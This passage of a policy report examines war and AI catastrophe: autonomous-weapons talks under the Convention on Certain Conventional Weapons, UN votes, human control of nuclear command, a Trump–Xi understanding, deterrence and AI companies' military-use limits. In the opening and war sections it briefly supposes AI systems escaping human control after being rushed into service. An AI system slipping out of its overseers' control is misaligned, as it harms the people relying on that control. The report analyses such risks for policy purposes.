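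Well-known individual estimates can also mix the two dangers. *The three main doctrines on the future of AI* (2025) lists several people's estimates of the risk of extinction from losing control of superintelligence. One is the 10 to 25 per cent given by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, but the paper notes that his figure includes "intentional misuse", so it does not show how much of the danger he attributes to loss of control.

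### War as a cause and as an aggravating factor

War can also contribute to a catastrophe that begins another way. Suppose an expert imagines 100 existential catastrophes involving AI. In 5 of them, a state sets out to destroy its enemies with AI weapons. In 10, AI helps turn a crisis into a nuclear war. In another 15, governments at war rush an unsafe AI system into service and lose control of it. War plays no part in the remaining 70.

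With the expert's beliefs unchanged, the share due to war is 5 per cent if only deliberate destruction with AI weapons counts, 15 per cent if the nuclear wars count too, and 30 per cent if disasters caused by AI systems that governments rushed into service also count. The 2020 survey's wording would give roughly the middle figure, because it required deliberate human action to be the immediate cause.

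In *The Precipice*, Ord put the chance of an existential catastrophe over the next century at about one in 1,000 from nuclear war and about one in ten from AI with the wrong goals. But he also guessed that perhaps a tenth of all existential risk would disappear if the great powers could be sure of not fighting one another. His total for all risks was about one in six, so great-power war would account for nearly two percentage points, about 17 times his figure for nuclear war. These are one philosopher's rough guesses, but an expert could consistently think that war is very unlikely to end civilisation directly and still see preventing it as one of the better ways to avoid losing control of AI.

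## What could restrain states

Restraints can act at several stages between a state's intention to destroy civilisation and the outcome. The threat of retaliation gives a government a reason not to attack. Arms treaties and AI companies' own limits make weapons harder to obtain or use, and human control of nuclear weapons makes a war less likely to spread. None of these would help people survive a collapse that had already begun.

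### The Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014, mostly within the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty restricting weapons that cause excessive suffering or have indiscriminate effects. Its detailed rules are in separate protocols, and a state can join some without joining others. According to A News, these cover weapons such as mines, incendiary weapons and blinding lasers. The 1995 laser protocol is an encouraging precedent because governments banned the weapon before armies depended on it. But many generals now expect autonomous drones to win wars, which blinding lasers were never likely to do.

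The convention's 128 parties decide by consensus, so one government can block a new protocol. They adopted a protocol on clearing unexploded munitions in 2003, but it did not ban any weapon. Antena 3, a Romanian broadcaster relaying a report in *The Guardian*, overlooks that protocol when it says the consensus rule has kept the convention from adopting any new weapons law for 30 years.

A group of government experts has worked on autonomous weapons since 2017. More and more states support a two-tier approach, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026). This approach would ban autonomous weapons that no army could use in line with international humanitarian law, which governs conduct in war, and limit the rest. States still disagree about which weapons belong in which tier and what the law already requires. Austria, Pakistan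 and the International Committee of the Red Cross think the law implicitly requires human control and judgement, while the United States regards these as useful guidance.

The experts finished their report in September 2026. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots Ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) reports that Russia and the United States insisted on removing references to the design, development and predictability of weapons. RBC-Ukraine reported that the two delegations spent about 15 hours amending the text and also removed a requirement that a person check targets identified by AI before a strike.

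The loss of "design and development" matters most for the danger of mass killing. A government planning a massacre would ignore rules on using its weapons. Other countries would have a better chance of stopping it while it was still designing the weapons and building the factories.

### The November 2026 conference

The parties review the convention every five years, and they met to do so in Geneva from 16 to 20 November 2026. In October, 50 states had asked the conference to order 25 days of negotiations in 2027 and a draft protocol by the end of that year, according to Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Talks* (2026). The Straits Times' *Russia plunges UN killer robot talks into 'procedural impasse'* reports that the United States proposed a five-year process leading to a non-binding text. On the first day, Russia objected to letting observers such as the European Union take part, and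 the conference could not adopt an agenda.

*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) gives the fullest account of the drafting. Løvold works for Lex International, which wants a treaty, and much of what he describes happened behind closed doors. At the start of the week, a clear majority wanted to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028. By Friday night, the protocol's supporters had accepted "an instrument" with both binding and non-binding parts. At about two in the morning, they offered to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions, without saying whether it would be binding. Russia reportedly rejected both the word "negotiate" and the prohibitions. An hour and a half later, the text said "elaborate" instead of "negotiate" and no longer included the prohibitions.

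The conference president confirmed part of this account when he told reporters that some delegations had objected to the word "negotiate", according to Yeni Şafak's *Countries agree at UN talks to develop international 'killer robots' pact*.

The experts now have two years to develop the instrument and recommend whether it should become a binding protocol. A News reports that the UN's disarmament chief, Izumi Nakamitsu, said a binding treaty was still possible. It is, but any party can block one in 2028, as Russia did in 2026. The convention will therefore place no new limit on autonomous weapons for at least two years, and armies will keep buying them in that time.

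### Where governments stand

Human Rights Watch counted 76 states in favour of negotiations in September, 70 of them parties to the convention. After the conference, The News International's *UN talks fail to ban AI 'Killer Robots'* (2026) put the number that wanted binding rules at nearly 100, and Antena 3 put it at more than 100. The states took no formal vote in Geneva, so these figures are estimates.

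Russia, the United States and Israel opposed a timetable for a binding treaty. Russia led the opposition, and diplomats told *The Guardian* that it had not acted in good faith, but that the American delegation had looked for a compromise. The United States largely prefers to let each country set its own controls in line with existing law.

China's position is less clear. It abstained in the UN vote of October 2026, but at the conference it expressed support for, or openness to, a new protocol. Laure de Roucy-Rochegonde, of the French Institute of International Relations, calls its position a "carefully cultivated ambiguity". Part of the ambiguity comes from the definition of lethal autonomous weapons that China proposed in 2018, which covers only systems that, among other things, nobody can stop once they have started. A ban based on that definition would still allow nearly every drone China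 might want to build.

Reports also conflict about France and Germany. Both joined the 50 states that asked for negotiations, but Antena 3 lists them among countries that preferred a non-binding agreement, along with Britain, Japan, South Korea and Turkey. France and Germany may have wanted to negotiate without committing themselves to the result.

The UN General Assembly can adopt resolutions without consensus. The table gives the votes on its yearly resolution about autonomous weapons, which show how isolated the opponents are. The 2026 figures come from the First Committee, where all members vote on disarmament resolutions before the full Assembly does.

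| Vote | For | Against | Abstained | United States |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2023 | 152 | 4 | 11 | For |
| December 2024 | 166 | 3 | 15 | For |
| December 2025 | 164 | 6 | 7 | Against |
| October 2026 | 163 | 5 | 9 | Against |

Support has barely changed since 2024, although the resolutions have grown more ambitious. The first asked for little more than a report, while the latest called for negotiations. The main exception is the United States, which moved from supporting the resolutions to opposing them.

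It made the same move on a separate resolution about military AI in general, which passed by 167 votes to 5 in December 2025. The American delegation said the resolution risked leading to global governance of AI, which it called "unwelcome and unhelpful", according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI*. Such Assembly resolutions are not binding, so even a unanimous vote would not stop a government from building a swarm.

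Voluntary declarations have also lost support. CIGI's *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails* reports that more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed a declaration on responsible military AI in Seoul in 2024. Only 35 of the 85 countries at the next summit, in Spain in February 2026, signed its successor. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit*, Britain, France, Germany and Ukraine signed, but the United States and China did not.

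### The case against a ban

Some governments argue that existing law is enough. Armies must already distinguish civilians from combatants, avoid disproportionate harm to civilians and take precautions before they attack, whatever weapon they use. The Genocide Convention of 1948 also forbids genocide by any means. The ICRC replies that commanders cannot properly apply the rules on protecting civilians if they cannot predict what their weapons will do. This is a good argument for clearer rules in ordinary wars, but it matters less for a government that wants to exterminate people, which would break a new law as readily as the old ones. To restrain such a government, a treaty would have to give other countries grounds for sanctions when they saw it preparing to attack.

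A further objection is that nobody could check whether states were complying. Inspectors can count missiles, but a drone that waits for a person's approval may look exactly like one that does not, and an army could convert one into the other with a software update. Stuart Russell's idea of factory inspections would not solve this, because Ukraine and Russia make millions of human-piloted drones. Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann suggested in 2013 that armies keep sealed electronic records of who approved each attack, which inspectors could examine after a suspicious one. These records could expose violations in a long war, but they would come too late to prevent a single enormous attack.

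Verification matters because of what the Dutch defence minister, Ruben Brekelmans, called a "prisoner's dilemma", as BTW Media reports. Each country would prefer a world in which nobody automates its weapons, but fears that its rivals will gain an advantage if it alone holds back. A simple example shows how good the inspections would have to be. Suppose a state values mutual restraint at 3 and an arms race at 1. Secret cheating is worth 5 if it works, but leads to an arms race if inspectors discover it. If *d* is the chance of discovery, restraint is the better choice when

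3 > 5(1 − *d*) + 1*d*

which is true when *d* is more than one half. If successful cheating were worth 9, inspectors would need a better than 75 per cent chance of catching it. The numbers are invented, but they show that inspections need not be perfect, and that they have to be better when a secret swarm could win a war outright.

The roboticist Ronald Arkin has argued that autonomous weapons might save lives, because machines could eventually follow the laws of war better than soldiers, who sometimes kill out of fear, anger or revenge. He may be right about armies that want to spare civilians, but a state that wants to kill civilians could use the same software to find them.

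The ICRC's proposal partly answers this objection because it would ban only unpredictable autonomous weapons and those designed or used to target people. A gun that shoots down missiles would remain legal, though with restrictions. The ban would still cover swarms that target people, the weapon that matters most for mass killing.

### A treaty outside the convention

States that want binding rules can also negotiate them elsewhere. Bruun and colleagues mention the General Assembly, or a process outside the United Nations like those that produced the bans on anti-personnel mines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008. Bonnie Docherty of Human Rights Watch, who worked on the cluster munitions treaty, told *The Guardian* that states could negotiate a treaty on autonomous weapons in 15 months.

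The obvious weakness of a treaty is that its opponents would stay out. Electe's *The Treaty That Explains Everything*, a company newsletter, argues that a treaty without the United States, Russia, China, Israel and India would regulate practically nothing. The mine ban suggests this is too pessimistic for some weapons. The United States never joined, but it stopped exporting anti-personnel mines and for many years used almost none. The ban also made it harder for other producers to find buyers.

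Drones would be harder to restrict by treaty than mines, because armies regard them as far more useful. The countries most able to build millions of drones are also the most likely to refuse to join. China's joining would make the biggest difference, since its companies supply many of the parts in other countries' drones.

Members can leave a treaty as well. In 2025, Estonia, Latvia, Lithuania, Finland and Poland decided to leave the mine ban treaty, openly and within its rules, because they feared a Russian invasion. Their withdrawal suggests that even law-abiding democracies will give up a restraint if they think a neighbour that hasn't accepted it might attack them.

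### Human control of nuclear weapons

If a drone war began anyway, rules about nuclear command might keep it from becoming much worse. In December 2025 the General Assembly demanded that people keep control and oversight of nuclear command systems, including any that use AI. The vote was 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, according to the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee*. Six of the nine nuclear-armed states voted against the resolution: the United States, Russia, Britain, France, Israel and North Korea. China, India and Pakistan did not vote against it.

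The United States, Britain and France promised in 2022 to keep people involved in every action critical to a decision on nuclear use. In November 2024 Presidents Biden and Xi agreed that humans should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. Russia has made no comparably clear public promise. The vote does not mean that six governments want machines to launch their missiles. Some of the opponents may have disliked the resolution's reference to eliminating nuclear weapons, or may not have wanted the Assembly to tell them how to run their forces.

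At a UN conference in December 2026, the 75 parties to the treaty that bans nuclear weapons also called for human control of weapons. All nine nuclear-armed states boycotted the conference, according to WPXI's *UN conference urges nuclear nations to ensure human control of all weapons*.

These promises cover only machines that launch missiles by themselves, one of the six paths to nuclear war that Maas and colleagues describe. A president could keep the promise and still order a launch after a false alarm from an AI system. No government lets its rivals inspect its launch systems, so outsiders cannot check whether the promises are kept. But leaders already want to make the launch decision themselves, so the promises are easy to keep and more believable than most arms control pledges.

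### What Trump and Xi agreed

Donald Trump and Xi Jinping discussed military AI in Shenzhen on 19 November 2026, while the weapons conference was meeting in Geneva. The next day, US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent told CNBC that they had agreed humans should always take part in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026). He added that AI should not be "autonomous for major military actions".

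China's state news agency, Xinhua, gave a vaguer version. Rediff's *Humans Will Always Control AI In Military Situations* (2026) quotes it as saying that Xi proposed working together to prevent security risks and keep AI under human control. *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that neither government has explained how the agreement would work.

The word "major" could leave many actions uncovered. A drone that attacks one boat on its own is probably not taking a major action, but a flash war would begin with that kind of incident. An agreement that helped to prevent a flash war would have to specify which weapons each navy may leave armed and unsupervised when their ships are close together, and how their commanders would contact each other if shooting started.

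The American government also continues to automate its forces. In September 2026 the Secretary of War, Pete Hegseth, announced a new Autonomous Warfare Command, according to Frudd (2026), in *Bessent*. Senator Mark Kelly introduced two bills in June to protect human judgement and responsibility in the armed forces, but neither had passed by late November. In Geneva, American delegates mentioned the Shenzhen talks but still hesitated to accept a binding treaty.

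Even so, the two countries with the most advanced military AI have said that people should make some decisions. If either openly broke this understanding, the other could cite it. The restraint is weak, but it required agreement between only two governments rather than 128.

### Retaliation

Deterrence works earlier in the chain than any of these agreements, by making an attack look like a bad bargain. A calculating government will hold back if

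chance of punishment × cost of punishment > gain from the attack

If a state expects to gain 10 units from an attack and to lose 30 if it is punished, a chance of punishment above one in three is enough to deter it. That chance is lower when the victim cannot trace the attack. For example, nobody is known to have been punished for the drone flights over Langley Air Force Base in 2023.

A large attack would be much harder to disown than a small intrusion. A swarm large enough to kill 100,000 people would need factories, stores and launch sites that spies and satellites might notice. Few governments could build one, and fewer still would have a reason to attack the victim. Deterrence should therefore work better against the attacks that most threaten civilisation, provided the victim waits to retaliate until it knows who was responsible.

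Under its nuclear policy of November 2024, Russia might also use nuclear weapons if it had reliable information about a mass launch of aircraft, missiles or drones across its border. Ukraine has since sent hundreds of drones into Russia in a single night without provoking a nuclear response. The threat may deter an attack that would endanger the Russian state, but it has not deterred smaller ones, evidently because Ukraine did not believe that Russia would respond to them with nuclear weapons.

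Deterrence also protects some people much better than others. A country with nuclear weapons, or a firm ally that has them, can threaten terrible retaliation, unlike a poor country without allies or a minority attacked by its own government. The governments most likely to use a swarm for genocide might therefore have little to fear. Retaliation is also little threat to a leader who no longer expects to survive. If deterrence fails between nuclear powers, carrying out the threat can itself spread the war.

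Information attacks are even harder to deter by retaliation. A military response to propaganda would look excessive, and the punishments used so far have been mild. After Russia interfered in the 2016 American election, American prosecutors charged staff of Russia's Internet Research Agency but had little hope of arresting them. American military hackers reportedly cut off the agency's internet access during the November 2018 elections. Russia continued to run influence operations afterwards.

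Governments can instead deter attacks by reducing what an attacker expects to gain. Nets and jammers make drone attacks less likely to succeed, and forged official messages are less likely to fool a public that knows how to check them. This kind of deterrence does not require identifying the attacker.

### What AI companies refuse to do

Companies can make some tools harder for a state to obtain. The large American developers prohibit customers from using their models for covert influence operations, and they close the accounts of customers who break this rule. But a state can avoid such rules by using an open model, and companies' limits on weapons use matter even less to a state that builds its own targeting software.

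If a company refuses to sell an army what it wants, the army may be able to buy it elsewhere. In 2018 Google decided not to renew a Pentagon contract for analysing drone footage after thousands of employees protested, and other firms took over the work. In early 2025 Google dropped its public promise not to develop AI for weapons.

The biggest test so far was a dispute in early 2026 between Anthropic and the US defence department, which now calls itself the Department of War. In a strategy memorandum that January, Defence Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered that the department's AI contracts allow "any lawful use". Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, replied in a public statement on 26 February that the company would keep two exceptions, for mass surveillance of Americans and for fully autonomous weapons. On 27 February Trump told federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth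 said he would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a step intended for suppliers that an enemy might use for sabotage.

In his statement, Amodei objected to autonomous weapons because current models were not reliable enough to control them, not on principle. He wrote that the weapons might prove critical for national defence, and he offered to help the department make them more reliable. A limit based on reliability will weaken as the models improve, and it would not stop a government from misusing a weapon that worked perfectly.

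OpenAI announced its own agreement with the department within hours. The contract language it published bars the department from using OpenAI's models to independently direct autonomous weapons where law, regulation or department policy requires human control. But the department can change its policy, and the policy then in force required "appropriate levels of human judgment" without banning autonomous weapons.

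Anthropic sued, and in March a federal judge in California temporarily blocked the government's measures, finding that they were probably unlawful retaliation for the company's public criticism. In April an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend a related designation under a different law. In a country with independent courts, a developer can resist its government for a while, but it cannot stop the government from getting AI elsewhere. Here, a competitor was ready to supply it the same day. A Chinese or Russian company would have much less chance of refusing.

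### Why no treaty covers information warfare

No treaty limits propaganda in the way the weapons convention limits mines. Governments tried in 1936, when the League of Nations produced a convention on radio. Its members promised to stop broadcasts that incited war or spread news they knew, or ought to have known, was false. Germany, Italy and Japan, whose broadcasts worried the other countries most, did not take part.

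In later attempts, states disagreed over what to forbid. In 2011 Russia, China and two Central Asian states proposed a code of conduct under which governments would curb information that undermined other countries' political or social stability. Western governments saw it as an excuse for censorship, because truthful reporting on corruption or a massacre can also undermine a government. A rule against falsehood alone would be narrower, but somebody would have to decide what was false, and a state could still mislead people with true stories.

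Checking compliance with an agreement on influence campaigns would be harder than with one on drones. A government can run a campaign through a private company using rented servers abroad, and it may use the same language model for routine office work. Many of the governments that would have to agree also run covert campaigns, as the United States did against China's vaccine in the Philippines.

The Genocide Convention makes direct and public incitement to genocide a crime, and in 2003 a United Nations tribunal convicted two founders of the Rwandan radio station RTLM partly for its broadcasts. Prosecutors could apply the same law to someone who used AI to call for extermination. States might also be able to agree to a narrow ban on forging each other's nuclear warnings or military orders, since every government relies on its own warnings and orders. Neither rule would prohibit a slow campaign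 to make a society distrust everything it hears.
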